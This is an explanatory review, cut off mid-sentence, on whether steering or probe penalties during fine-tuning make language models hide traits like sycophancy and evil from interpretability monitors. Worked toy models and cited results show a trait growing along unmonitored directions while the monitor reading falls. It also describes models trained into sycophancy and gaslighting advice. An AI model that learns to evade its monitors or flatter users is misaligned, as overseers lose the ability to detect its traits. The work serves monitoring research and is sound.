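# Does steering a model during training teach it to hide traits from interpretability monitors?

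## The question and the concepts it needs

Language models pick up character traits from their training text, and some of these are unwelcome, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them regardless of the facts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, have learned to find internal patterns that accompany such traits. A developer can use a trait's pattern during training, so that the model acquires less of the trait, or afterwards, to check the finished model for it. However, a pattern that has been used in training may no longer work as a check.

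A company might fine-tune a chat model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. Here the texts are support conversations that contain product knowledge, but in most of them the agent agrees with whatever the customer says. Without intervention, training will teach the model both the product knowledge and the sycophancy. The company also has a sycophancy vector, a list of numbers that captures how the model's internal activity differs between sycophantic answers and plain ones. It can add the vector to that activity during training, use it to check the model for sycophancy, or do both. If it does both and the check finds no sycophancy, either the model did not become sycophantic, or it did and training changed its internals so that the check no longer detects it.

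Two studies cover the training half of this experiment. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on sycophantic answers. A second model graded its sycophancy at 94.1 out of 100. When they added the sycophancy vector during training, the grade was 56.2. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) did much the same with three models. Fine-tuning alone raised sycophancy to at least 89 per cent on each model. With the vector at its strongest setting, sycophancy ended at 59.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, 27.9 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and 76.4 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B. Each number comes from a single run. A good deal of sycophancy therefore remained, but Tang and colleagues scored only what the models wrote, so their results don't show whether it would have set off a monitor.

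### Activations and trait vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and the activation *h* is its value at a given layer and token.

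A list of numbers such as *h* is also a point in a space with many dimensions. Its projection onto a direction *v* measures how far it lies in that direction. The projection is calculated by multiplying *h* and *v* entry by entry, adding up the products (written *h·v*), and dividing by the length of *v*. Much of interpretability relies on the idea that concepts and traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space.

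To find the direction for a trait, Grant and colleagues follow a recipe that Runjin Chen and co-workers published in 2025. They have a model answer questions that tend to bring the trait out, once under instructions to show the trait and once under instructions to avoid it. A judge model throws out answers that do not fit their instructions. They then run the model they want to study on both piles of text, record its activations at every layer, average them over the answer tokens, and subtract:

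*v* = (mean activation on trait-showing text) − (mean activation on trait-free text)

The result is a trait vector *v*, which Chen and co-workers call a persona vector. Each layer has its own, and the developer usually picks one layer. A monitor is any method of assessing the model from its activations after training or in deployment. The simplest monitor is the projection of the activations onto *v*.

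A vector computed as a difference of averages can capture more than the trait it is named after. Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on made-up answers while adding a hallucination vector. The vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. At the strongest setting, hallucination was still at 77.3 per cent, but the share of harmful requests in a standard test that the model complied with had dropped from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent. They think much of this drop may be the return of refusals that the model had lost through training on the hallucination data.

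### Probes and AUC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the model's behaviour from its activations. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) places such classifiers under concept-based interpretability, which works from the top down: researchers begin with a concept they already have and look for it inside the model. A linear probe computes a score

*z*(*h*) = *w·h* + *b*

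and reports the trait when *z* is above zero. The weights *w* define a direction, much as a trait vector does, but they come from fitting labelled examples and not from subtracting two averages.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, give a typical recipe for training a probe. They had Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, respond to toxic internet comments and averaged the activations over each response. They used a separate text classifier to label each response toxic or non-toxic, then fitted a logistic regression (a linear score converted to a probability) on 500 responses. They repeated this with different samples to get ten probes. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is well above what random directions would give in so large a space, but far below the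 1 that ten copies of the same toxicity direction would give.

Steering experiments provide similar evidence. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, can also reduce sycophancy, even though they have low cosine similarity to a purpose-built sycophancy vector. The best of them achieved 68 per cent of the purpose-built vector's effect on a Gemma model and 98 per cent on a Qwen model. The paper adds that low cosine similarity between two vectors does not prove that they work through separate mechanisms. For monitoring, these results mean that a reading along one direction can miss changes along others.

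Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen example with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a probe gives three sycophantic answers scores of 3, 2 and 0.5, and three non-sycophantic answers scores of 1, −1 and −2. The sycophantic answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

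If training then lowers all six scores by 4, their order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.89. But every score is now below zero, so the probe raises no alarm. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened to their own models, and that resetting the threshold repairs much of the damage. An AUC therefore has to be reported together with where the threshold is. AUC also doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves. A probe can have a high AUC even on a model that never flatters anyone, because the model can still process flattering text differently from plain text, and the probe can detect that difference.

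### Loss, gradient and adapters

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes its correction. At every position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Each training step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this thousands of times.

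One can compute the same derivative for an activation *h*. The negative gradient −∂*L*/∂*h*, where *L* is the loss, gives the direction in which a small shift of *h* would reduce the loss fastest. If it points partly along the trait vector *v*, the gradient is amplifying, and the data push the model further towards the trait. If it points partly the other way, the gradient is attenuating. Training changes *h* only by changing the weights that produce it. The push along *v* does not fully explain how a model acquires a trait. Grant and colleagues found an amplifying gradient at the start of ordinary fine-tuning in every setting they plotted except sycophancy, where it was very slightly attenuating, yet that model went on to score 94.1 for sycophancy.

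Most of the experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. The original weight matrix *W* stays frozen, and training learns a correction *BA*, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million entries, while *B* and *A* at rank 64 have 512,000 in total. Grant and colleagues attached rank-64 adapters to all the linear parts of the model, so the layers before and after the steered one can also learn, while a simple monitor reads only one layer.

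### Three uses of a direction in training

In preventative steering, the developer adds *αv* to *h* at a chosen layer throughout fine-tuning, where *α* is the steering strength, and stops when training ends. The usual explanation, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift along that direction to fit the data, so less of the shift ends up in the weights. Inoculation prompting aims for the same result by asking for the trait in the training prompts and dropping the request afterwards.

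One way to block a direction is concept ablation, which removes the component of each activation along that direction during fine-tuning, so later layers can't use it. Another is gradient removal, which leaves the activations unchanged and removes only the part of the training signal that lies along the direction.

Training against a probe brings the probe's verdict into the objective. In the version with a probe penalty, Wehner and Fritz minimise

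*L*<sub>total</sub> = *L*<sub>LM</sub> + *λ* · *p*<sub>probe</sub>(*h*)

where *L*<sub>LM</sub> is the ordinary loss on the text, *p*<sub>probe</sub> is the probability of toxicity according to the probe, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. The gradient passes through the probe, so part of every training step goes directly towards lowering the probe's score, by whatever change in the activations achieves that. Other researchers have used a probe's scores to label preferred answers or to set a reward.

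### Four outcomes

Activations are obfuscated when a monitor does not detect a trait in them but the model still shows the trait in its behaviour. The term does not imply that the model intends to hide anything, since training may simply have produced weights that give rise to the behaviour without the signal that the monitor measures. A low reading after training can have more than one explanation. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to test the model's behaviour and also use a retrained probe, which is a new probe of the same type fitted to the model's activations after training.

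| Outcome | Behaviour | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait not learned | Trait absent | No alarm | No alarm |
| Learned and visible | Trait present | Alarm | Alarm |
| Learned, hidden from this probe | Trait present | No alarm | Alarm |
| Learned, hidden from this type of probe | Trait present | No alarm | No alarm |

Only the two hidden outcomes count as obfuscation, and one should worry a developer much more than the other. If a retrained probe detects the trait, the information is still accessible, and a few hundred new examples are enough to retrain the probe. However, somebody has to label those examples, which requires another way of recognising the trait. If no probe of that type can detect the trait, retraining does not help.

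Even then, the failure applies only to that type of probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares linear probes with non-linear ones, which first pass the activation through an extra layer and can draw a curved boundary between the two classes. A curved boundary could detect a trait that no straight boundary can. Since the model computes its output from its activations, some function of them must predict the behaviour, though that function may be very hard to find.

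A trait the model never learned and a trait hidden from the whole type of probe have the same entries in the probe columns. Only the model's behaviour distinguishes them. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity as a tractable test case, and anyone can check for it by reading the output. Reading the output is not enough to check for deception, the trait for which developers would most like to rely on monitors.

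Wehner and Fritz also track held-out probes, which they fit on separate data before training and never use in training. If the probe in the loss stops working but the held-out probes still work, the model has learned to evade that particular probe and little else has changed.

Real models seldom fit one row exactly. Grant and colleagues' steered model scored 56.2 on sycophancy, so it had learned part of the trait, and an accurate monitor should give it a reading between those of a clean model and a fully sycophantic one. A reading that fell further than the behaviour did would be evidence of obfuscation.

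### Where the worry comes from

The suspicion that training can make a monitor less reliable predates trait vectors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised it in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to go wrong. He wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He then stated the general principle: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." MIRI's abridged edition, last updated in May 2025, keeps this wording.

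In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, and the name stuck. He argued that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on what an interpretability technique finds when examining that method, because they need the technique to learn that the model is misbehaving. He was responding to an OpenAI paper on chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, so the monitor he discussed read text rather than activations. He also argued that any decision about a model that draws on the monitor's findings applies some of the same pressure as training on them directly.

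Both warnings are now cited in a debate over whether interpretability should be used in training at all, but they leave unclear whether they apply to preventative steering. Mowshowitz defines the forbidden technique as training an AI using interpretability techniques, which would include adding a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning. However, the reason he and Yudkowsky give applies only to training that optimises against what a detector finds. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, includes this narrower condition in his definition, which requires that an interpretability system feed into the loss or the reward. Preventative steering uses a vector from interpretability research, but its loss is still the ordinary next-token loss, with no term that falls when a monitor's reading falls.

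## Where the pressure comes from: a small model trained in four ways

Gradient removal uses an ordinary loss and can hide a trait completely, so an ordinary loss alone does not make a training method safe for monitors. A toy model with two adjustable numbers illustrates how this happens and what steering does differently. Its results come from arithmetic and do not show how large these effects are in a language model.

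One number, *a*, is the model's position along the known trait vector. The other, *b*, is its position along another direction that also produces the trait, though less efficiently. The amount of the trait in the model's output is

*y* = *a* + 0.3*b*

The monitor reads *a* and nothing else. Both numbers start at 0, the training text shows the trait at a level of 0.75, and the loss is half the squared error:

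*L* = ½(*y* − 0.75)²

The error is *e* = *y* − 0.75. The derivative of the loss is *e* with respect to *a* and 0.3*e* with respect to *b*, so a training step of size *η* changes *a* by −*ηe* and *b* by −0.3*ηe*. The table shows the values that *a* and *b* converge to under each kind of training. The last column gives the trait output after the developer removes any steering vector or block.

| Training | *a* (monitor reading) | *b* | Trait output |
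|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Steering, strength 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering, strength 2 | −1.15 | −0.34 | −1.25 |
| Gradient removal or concept ablation along *a* | 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Penalty on *a*² | 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

### Removing the error

Plain training starts with an error of −0.75, so both numbers rise, *b* at 0.3 times the pace of *a*. They stop when *a* + 0.3 × 0.3*a*, or 1.09*a*, reaches 0.75. The monitor misses the small part of the trait that comes from *b*, but its reading is still approximately right. This is because training changes the model most along the direction with the strongest effect on the output, which happens to be the direction the monitor reads.

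Steering with strength *s* changes the output during training to *a* + *s* + 0.3*b*. At a strength of 0.75, the error is zero before the first step, so *a* and *b* don't change. When the developer removes the vector, the model shows no more of the trait than it did at the start. At a strength of 0.5, an error of −0.25 remains, and the model learns that much of the trait. At a strength of 2, the error is +1.25, and training lowers both *a* and *b* until the steered output is 0.75. Without the vector, the model then shows less of the trait than it did before fine-tuning. At any strength, the trained model's output without the vector is 0.75 − *s*.

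The ratio between the two numbers matters more for monitoring. Steering changes the size of the error and can reverse its sign, but *b* still gets 0.3 times the push that *a* gets. So in the toy model, the monitor reads about 92 per cent of the trait output after plain training and the same share after steering of any strength.

The two strengths in the table come from Grant and colleagues. They added a vector for an "evil" persona to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any fine-tuning and measured the loss on text written in that persona. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75. At 2, their usual strength, it was higher than with no vector. Their explanation for the rise is the same as for the toy: beyond the minimum, the vector supplies more than the data require, and training counteracts it.

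### Closing the monitored route

Gradient removal eliminates the gradient for *a* but not for *b*. The error is still −0.75, so *b* increases until 0.3*b* = 0.75, at *b* = 2.5. Concept ablation keeps *a* from reaching the later layers, so the output during training is just 0.3*b* and changing *a* has no effect on the loss. Training therefore raises *b* to 2.5 again. In both cases the model has fully learned the trait, but the monitor reads zero. A retrained probe would find the trait easily because *b* has changed a lot.

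Learning through *b* is slower. Each step moves *b* by 0.3 times the error, and only 0.3 of that movement reaches the output, so the error shrinks at a rate of 0.09, compared with 1.09 in plain training. With a step size of 0.1, plain training comes within 1 per cent of its target after 40 steps, while the blocked model takes about 510.

The two blocks give the same result only because *a* starts at zero. Suppose the model already has a little of the trait, with *a* = 0.2. Gradient removal doesn't change *a*, and the 0.2 still reaches the later layers, so *b* supplies only the remaining 0.55 and the output ends at 0.75 as before. Under ablation, the later layers never receive the 0.2, so *b* supplies the full 0.75. When the developer lifts the ablation, the 0.2 is added back and the output rises to 0.95, more than plain training would have produced.

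In the toy, *b* already exists and already produces the trait. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show that a blocked concept can return without any such spare direction. Their linear model has three parts. An encoder *W* turns the input into activations, a projection *P* deletes the directions that encode the unwanted concept when the block begins, and a head *w* computes the prediction from what is left. While the projection stays in place, the column of *W* that encodes the concept changes at the rate

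−(*Pw*) · E(*δx*)

Here *x* is the amount of the concept in an input, *δ* is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction (roughly, the error on that input), and E is the average over the training data. E(*δx*) measures how closely the remaining errors track the concept. As long as it is not zero, a new encoding of the concept grows along *Pw*, the direction from which the head already reads the legitimate features. The old encoding receives no gradient, so it does not change.

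Regrowth begins at the first step because its rate does not depend on how much of the new encoding already exists. With a squared loss, E(*δx*) starts equal in size to the concept's coefficient in the best linear prediction of the target, so a concept that helps more with the task returns faster. Regrowth stops once the errors are no longer correlated with the concept. Fel and colleagues derived the formula for a projection, but the same factor also explains the toy model's behaviour under steering. If the steering vector cancels the error, E(*δx*) stays at zero and the new encoding does not grow.

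Fel and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, call this process circumvention rather than obfuscation. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* turns the point into a design principle, "not to fight against gradient descent". It argues that if the data imply that a model needs a concept, projecting the concept's direction out of the gradient will eventually fail, because the model will find another way to express the concept. Goodfire is developing training methods of this kind, so it has a stake in the claim that some of them avoid the problem. The linear derivation does not depend on that claim.

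### Taxing the reading

A probe penalty still lets the model move in both directions but penalizes movement in one of them. In the toy model, the developer adds ½*λa*² to the loss, where *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The push on *a* now has to overcome the penalty, while *b* is not penalized.

At first *a* does most of the moving. While *b* is still close to 0, *a* settles where the push from the data and the push from the penalty balance, at 0.75/(1 + *λ*). For a weight of 1 that is 0.375, half the level that plain training reaches. A developer who stopped here would have good reason to be pleased: the trait is at half strength, and the monitor agrees. But half the error is still there, and it keeps pushing *b* upwards. With a step size of 0.1, the run continues like this:

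| Training steps | Monitor reading | *b* | Trait output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 2.23 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 2.47 | 0.75 |

From about step 20, the monitor's reading falls while the trait grows. Anyone watching only the monitor would conclude that the penalty was working increasingly well.

A heavier penalty does not help. For any positive weight, the loss and the penalty can both reach zero only at *a* = 0 and *b* = 2.5, so every run ends there. A weight of 9 holds the output down to 0.075 in the early phase, instead of 0.375, but this leaves a larger error for *b* to correct, so *b* grows nearly twice as fast. Short runs can therefore make a penalty look successful, and the strongest penalty looks best. Real training can show a similar delay. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which penalises selected internal features when fine-tuning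 pushes them towards misalignment, reports that misalignment can re-emerge if training goes on long enough.

### What makes hiding more or less likely

Training favours hiding only when some error remains and the developer has blocked or penalised the direction that the monitor reads. Steering at 0.75 leaves no error. Steering at 2 leaves a large one, but training can change *a* and *b* equally easily in response, so the change shows up on the monitor. Blocks and penalties leave the error in place and turn training away from the only direction that the monitor reads. A developer can use the same trait vector for all of these methods, so knowing that a method "uses interpretability in training" doesn't help much in predicting whether it will lead to hiding.

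The pressure is weaker if the model can fit the data harmlessly. In the support conversations from the opening example, an agent sometimes agrees with a customer because the customer is right. A model that has learned about the product can predict those answers without becoming sycophantic. Let *n* be the strength of such a skill, and let the output on the training text be *a* + 0.3*b* + 0.5*n*. On other text, *n* adds nothing to the trait.

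With *a* blocked, training relies on both *b* and *n*. It ends near *b* = 0.66 and *n* = 1.10, with trait output on other text at about 0.20. Without the skill, that output would be 0.75. The penalty leads to the same endpoint because it affects neither *b* nor *n*. Plain training with *n* available leaves the trait at 0.61, so the skill alone accounts for part of the improvement and the block accounts for the rest.

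How much the skill helps depends on how easily it fits the data. If its coefficient is *c*, the trait output on other text is

0.75 × 0.09 / (0.09 + *c*²)

A coefficient of 1 brings the output down to 0.06, while a coefficient of 0.1 leaves it at 0.68. So a block can work well if the harmless explanation is easier to learn than the hidden form of the trait, but may barely work if the harmless explanation is much harder to learn.

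Researchers knew about this kind of competition between features well before anyone steered language models. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network that learned to sort points in a plane into two classes. After a slight shift, the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes, and the network ignored the vertical one. Examples that the network already classified correctly contributed little gradient, so too little remained for it to learn to use the vertical coordinate.

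The post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a researcher who has worked on concept ablation, applies similar reasoning to interventions in training. An intervention has to be very robust if the model can only do well on the task by breaking it. If the model could also do well in some acceptable way, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that alternative is to learn. The author expects these methods to work best when they steer a model towards one of several possible generalisations, but calls this an intuition that needs testing.

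However, the alternative has to explain the same part of the data. Goodfire gives the example of a model trained on mathematics written in pirate-speak, whose developers might want it to learn the mathematics without the speech. According to Goodfire, simply projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails, because the model learns the speech in a way the projection doesn't block. The toy model suggests that this happens because mathematical skill does not help predict pirate vocabulary, so the error on those words remains and keeps pushing the model towards pirate speech.

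Penalizing large changes also weakens the pressure. The toy model lets *b* grow to 2.5 without penalty, but many fine-tuning recipes include weight decay, which pulls weights back towards zero. Suppose the developer adds 0.045(*a*² + *b*²) to the loss. Plain training still reaches an output of 0.69. When *a* is blocked, the output stops at 0.375, because the hidden route needs a much larger change for the same effect. How far this protects a real model depends on how inefficient its hidden routes are, which the toy model doesn't measure.

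### What the toy leaves out

In the toy model, training moves *a* and *b* directly and separately, but in a network, a single weight change moves the activations at many tokens. Grant and colleagues worked out that the change at one token also depends on the gradients at all the other tokens in the sequence. When they measured the effect of a single training step, the activations had moved only roughly in the direction the gradient indicated. A push along a trait vector may therefore also move the activations in other directions, including ones nobody monitors.

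A network also has many layers that can rebuild a blocked concept. In a version of their linear model with residual connections, Fel and colleagues find that every block before the projection receives the same push to rebuild the concept.

Gradient removal and concept ablation are nearly equivalent in the toy model, but real models can respond to them very differently. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on data that made it broadly misaligned. Removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients made no difference.

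The toy predicts that the trait comes back in both cases. But the ablation also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the remaining directions may have been too poor a substitute for the model to learn that behaviour before the run ended. The toy would behave the same way if *b* had a very small coefficient. Reducing the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.03 makes the blocked run take a hundred times as long.

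The two directions in the toy model are also straight and fixed. In a real model, the direction that encodes a trait can drift during training, and the trait can end up in a form that no linear probe can detect. Fel and colleagues saw both happen in image models. Drift is also a problem for steering, because a vector computed before training could supply something other than the trait by the end.

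The toy model's most important assumption for steering is that the vector captures the whole trait. Suppose that sycophancy consists of flattery and giving in during arguments, that the training text shows them at levels of 0.75 and 0.4, and that each has its own error. Suppose also that the developer's vector captures only the flattery. After plain training, the model has learned both behaviors, and a monitor that reads the vector flags it. Steering at 0.75 removes the flattery error but not the other one, so the model still learns to give in at the full level of 0.4, while the monitor reads zero.

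Steering put no pressure on the model to hide anything here. The model gives in to users exactly as much as it would have after plain training. But it no longer produces the flattery that used to set off the monitor, so a clean reading is now weaker evidence that the model doesn't give in. A monitor built from different data that also detects giving in would not have this blind spot.

Something like this may have happened in the evil model that Grant and colleagues trained with steering at a strength of 2. With the vector removed, its activations lay further from the trait than the original model's, yet a judge still scored its answers 33 out of 100 for evil. This combination is possible when the vector captures only part of the trait. The two-number toy cannot produce it, because its reading and its trait output always fall together.

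## What preventative steering does to the gradient in real models

In the toy model, a steering vector stronger than the data require reverses the gradient's push along the trait direction. Grant and colleagues measured the same reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This reversal explains part of how steering protects a model, but it also occurred on hallucination data, where the model still learned to hallucinate almost as much as it would have without steering.

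### The procedure

Chen and co-workers introduced preventative steering in the same 2025 paper as the recipe for trait vectors. Grant and colleagues apply it in four steps:

1. Compute the trait vector *v* from the original model and keep it fixed.
2. Run a batch of training text through the model. At the output of one layer, replace the activation *h* at every token with *h* + *αv*, and let the later layers work from the result.
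3. Compute the ordinary next-token loss and adjust the adapters to lower it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.
4. Stop adding the vector, and use the model with its own activations *h*.

The term *αv* is a constant, so no change to the weights affects it. It affects the gradient only by changing the model's predictions. With the vector added, the model makes different errors on the same text, and each training step corrects those errors instead of the ones the model would otherwise have made.

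The main experiment steers at the 20th of 28 layers, with *v* set to the vector for an "evil" persona and *α* set to 2. The training set contains 4,681 conversations, with answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself wrote when instructed to be evil. In the first conversation, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting them and cutting them off from other people. A training run takes about 15 minutes on one H100 GPU. Afterwards, GPT-4.1-mini scores 200 of the trained model's answers for evil, from 0 to 100.

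The original model scores 0. Fine-tuning raises the score to 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. On a milder version of the data, the scores are 34.3 without steering and 1.3 with it.

A developer can also steer at every layer, as in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025). Each layer's addition stays in the residual stream and the next layer adds to it, so these steering strengths are not comparable to those used at a single layer.

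### The push before and during training

To see which way the data push the model, Grant and colleagues compute the cosine between the negative gradient and the trait vector at each token,

*C* = cos(−∂*L*/∂*h*, *v*)

and average it over the tokens of the answers. A positive value means an amplifying gradient, and a negative value an attenuating one. On the first 200 evil conversations, before any training, the average was 0.0122. With the vector in place it was −0.0214. Both values are tiny, since any single direction captures only a sliver of a gradient in so large a space. When the team changed the gradient along this direction by hand, however, the amount of evil the model learned changed with it.

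Adding any vector tends to make the gradient push the model back somewhat along that vector. A random vector of the same length shifted the gradient along its own direction even more than the evil vector did. But the data had not been pushing the model along the random direction, so there was no push to reverse.

Most of the change that steering makes to the gradient lies outside the direction of the evil vector. Grant and colleagues took the difference between the gradients with and without the vector, and looked for the directions that account for most of it. One direction accounts for 65.2 per cent of its squared size, so the change is quite concentrated, but that direction has a cosine of only 0.254 with the evil vector. The team calculates from these figures that at most about 8 per cent of the squared change lies along the evil vector. A monitor that projects activations onto *v* therefore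 measures a small part of what steering changes.

The reversal is also strongest at the start. Over the steered run, the cosine with the vector in place shrank from −0.0226 to −0.0040. These values were measured on the first 100 conversations, so the starting value is slightly different. By the end, the model had adjusted to the vector and little was left to correct. The behaviour follows a similar course, with the evil score jumping early in the steered run and then levelling off.

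If the vector is far too strong, the model cannot adjust. When Grant and colleagues used a strength of 100, the model produced strings of code fragments and scored 0 for coherence. It also scored close to 0 for evil, but only because it no longer wrote sentences.

When the gradient in the steered run was measured without the vector, its cosine rose instead, from 0.0122 to 0.0308. This data therefore pushes the finished model, run without the vector, towards evil more strongly than it pushed the original model. That makes sense if steering has moved the model away from the data. The result also suggests that a developer who steers in one round of fine-tuning but not in the next, on similar data, may lose the protection quickly, though Grant and colleagues did not test this.

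### Which vectors protect, and at what cost

Steering could in principle work another way. The model might learn to be evil only when the vector is present, so that removing the vector removes the cue. Any vector could serve as such a cue, so Grant and colleagues tried two others, scaled to the same length as the evil vector. The model's evil score was 98 per cent of its unsteered level with a random vector and 95 per cent with a sycophancy vector. An arbitrary cue is clearly not enough, although a test with a different system prompt showed that the context of training does play some part.

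Steering with one trait's vector during training can also limit another trait, but the effect is not symmetric. At a strength of 5, the evil vector cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2 in a model trained on sycophantic data, while the sycophancy vector only cut evil from 91.7 to 81.4. Measurements on the untrained model had suggested this asymmetry. Adding the evil vector made the gradient attenuating along both trait vectors, but with the sycophancy vector added, the gradient along the evil vector was still amplifying at the steered layer. Steering against one trait may therefore also change a monitor's readings for another.

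Stronger steering gives more protection. On the ordinary evil data, the score falls from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. To test whether steering also blocks harmless learning, Grant and colleagues put every answer in the evil data into capital letters, so that the data taught both a harmful trait and a harmless habit. A selective method would block the trait but still let the model learn the habit.

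| Steering strength | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

At a strength of 1, steering removes about a third of the evil score and hardly affects the capitals. At 3, it removes four fifths of the evil score, but also almost all of the capitals. The low evil scores at high strengths therefore come partly from the model carrying over less of everything in its training data. Results at a strength of 9 do little to recommend the method, at least when the developer wants the model to learn something from the same text.

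Steering can also change how often a model refuses. When Tang and colleagues steered against hallucination, compliance with harmful requests fell, mostly at strengths up to 1.25, where all three of their models still hallucinated in more than 96 per cent of cases. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects and sometimes increased compliance. On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance in one test of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe prompts in another test rose from 42 to 59 per cent. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes in compliance.

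### More than removing the need to move

The usual explanation, as Tang and colleagues word it, is that the optimiser "never needs to encode the trait in weights". If that were the whole explanation, steering would at best leave the model as it was before training.

The loss gives a way to check. Steering adds *αv* at every token, so the chain rule connects the loss to the push along *v*:

d*L*/d*α* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (∂*L*/∂*h*<sub>*t*</sub>) · *v*

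The sum runs over all token positions *t*. While the total push along *v* is amplifying, the right-hand side is negative, so a slightly stronger vector lowers the loss; once the push is attenuating, it raises the loss. The loss is therefore lowest where the push changes sign, when the vector supplies just as much movement along *v* as the data require. Grant and colleagues checked this on 44 curves, with two vectors, two datasets and various prompts, and each time the lowest loss was close to the point where the push changed sign.

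For the evil data, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.75, the value also used in the toy model, and the usual explanation fits up to that point. But steering at 0.75 removed the trait completely in the toy model, while most of it remains in the real model, where the score is still 63.3 at a strength of 1. Most of the protection comes at strengths above 0.75, where the loss rises. At the usual strength of 2, the average loss per token is 3.968, compared with 3.703 without steering.

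Whether steering protects the model depends on the direction of the errors it causes, not just on how much it raises the loss. Correcting predictions that are too evil makes the model less evil. The random vector raised the loss to 3.938, nearly as much as the evil vector did, but had almost no effect on what the model learned.

In a second test, Grant and colleagues took the model that scored 91.7, which already had the trait, and fine-tuned it on the same evil data again. This model already fit the data, so a vector that only removed the need to learn would leave it unchanged. Without steering, the second round ended at 91.4. Steering at a strength of 2 lowered that score by 61 points, to about 30, and a strength of 9 lowered it by 88 points. A model that started at 0 ended at almost the same scores when steered at these strengths. The final score after steered training therefore depends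 on the steering strength and hardly at all on the starting score, as in the toy model.

Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own answers to medical questions while adding a trait vector at all layers. Such text does not push the model to change, because a model's average loss on its own samples is lowest when nothing disturbs its predictions. The minimum is therefore at a steering strength of zero, and any positive strength is already beyond it. Sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their ordinary low levels to about zero, whereas they should have stayed the same if steering only cancelled the data's effect on the model. The same happened on correct medical answers from another source. The evil score started at zero and could not fall further.

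Chen and Arditi did not measure gradients, so a reversed push from the gradient is an inference from their scores. But it is hard to see what else would lower a trait when the training text teaches the model nothing about it.

Another experiment tested whether a model can still learn new facts while it is being steered. The model was trained on 1,000 facts about events after its training cut-off, each presented in 20 question-and-answer conversations. Training a model on facts it doesn't know can also teach it to make things up, because its existing knowledge gives it little basis for telling a new fact from an invented one. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 per cent, but it also made the model hallucinate more. Fine-tuning with preventative steering at a strength of 1.25 left hallucination at its original level and raised accuracy to 79 per cent. Inference-time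 steering, which subtracts the vector from the fine-tuned model's activations whenever it answers, had the same effect on hallucination but cut accuracy to 37 per cent.

Steering reduces learning here too, lowering accuracy by 14 points, but the alternative lowers it much more. With the capital letters, single-layer steering that was strong enough to give strong protection reduced learning far more. One difference may be that the capitals were a feature of the same evil answers that steering was supposed to block, while the facts were the whole content of the training set.

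### Why the counter-push differs from a probe penalty

A method that pushes activations away from a trait vector sounds very much like training against a monitor. The reading along *v* may well fall, and a probe penalty also makes it fall. But the two pushes come from different places. Under steering, the push on an activation is

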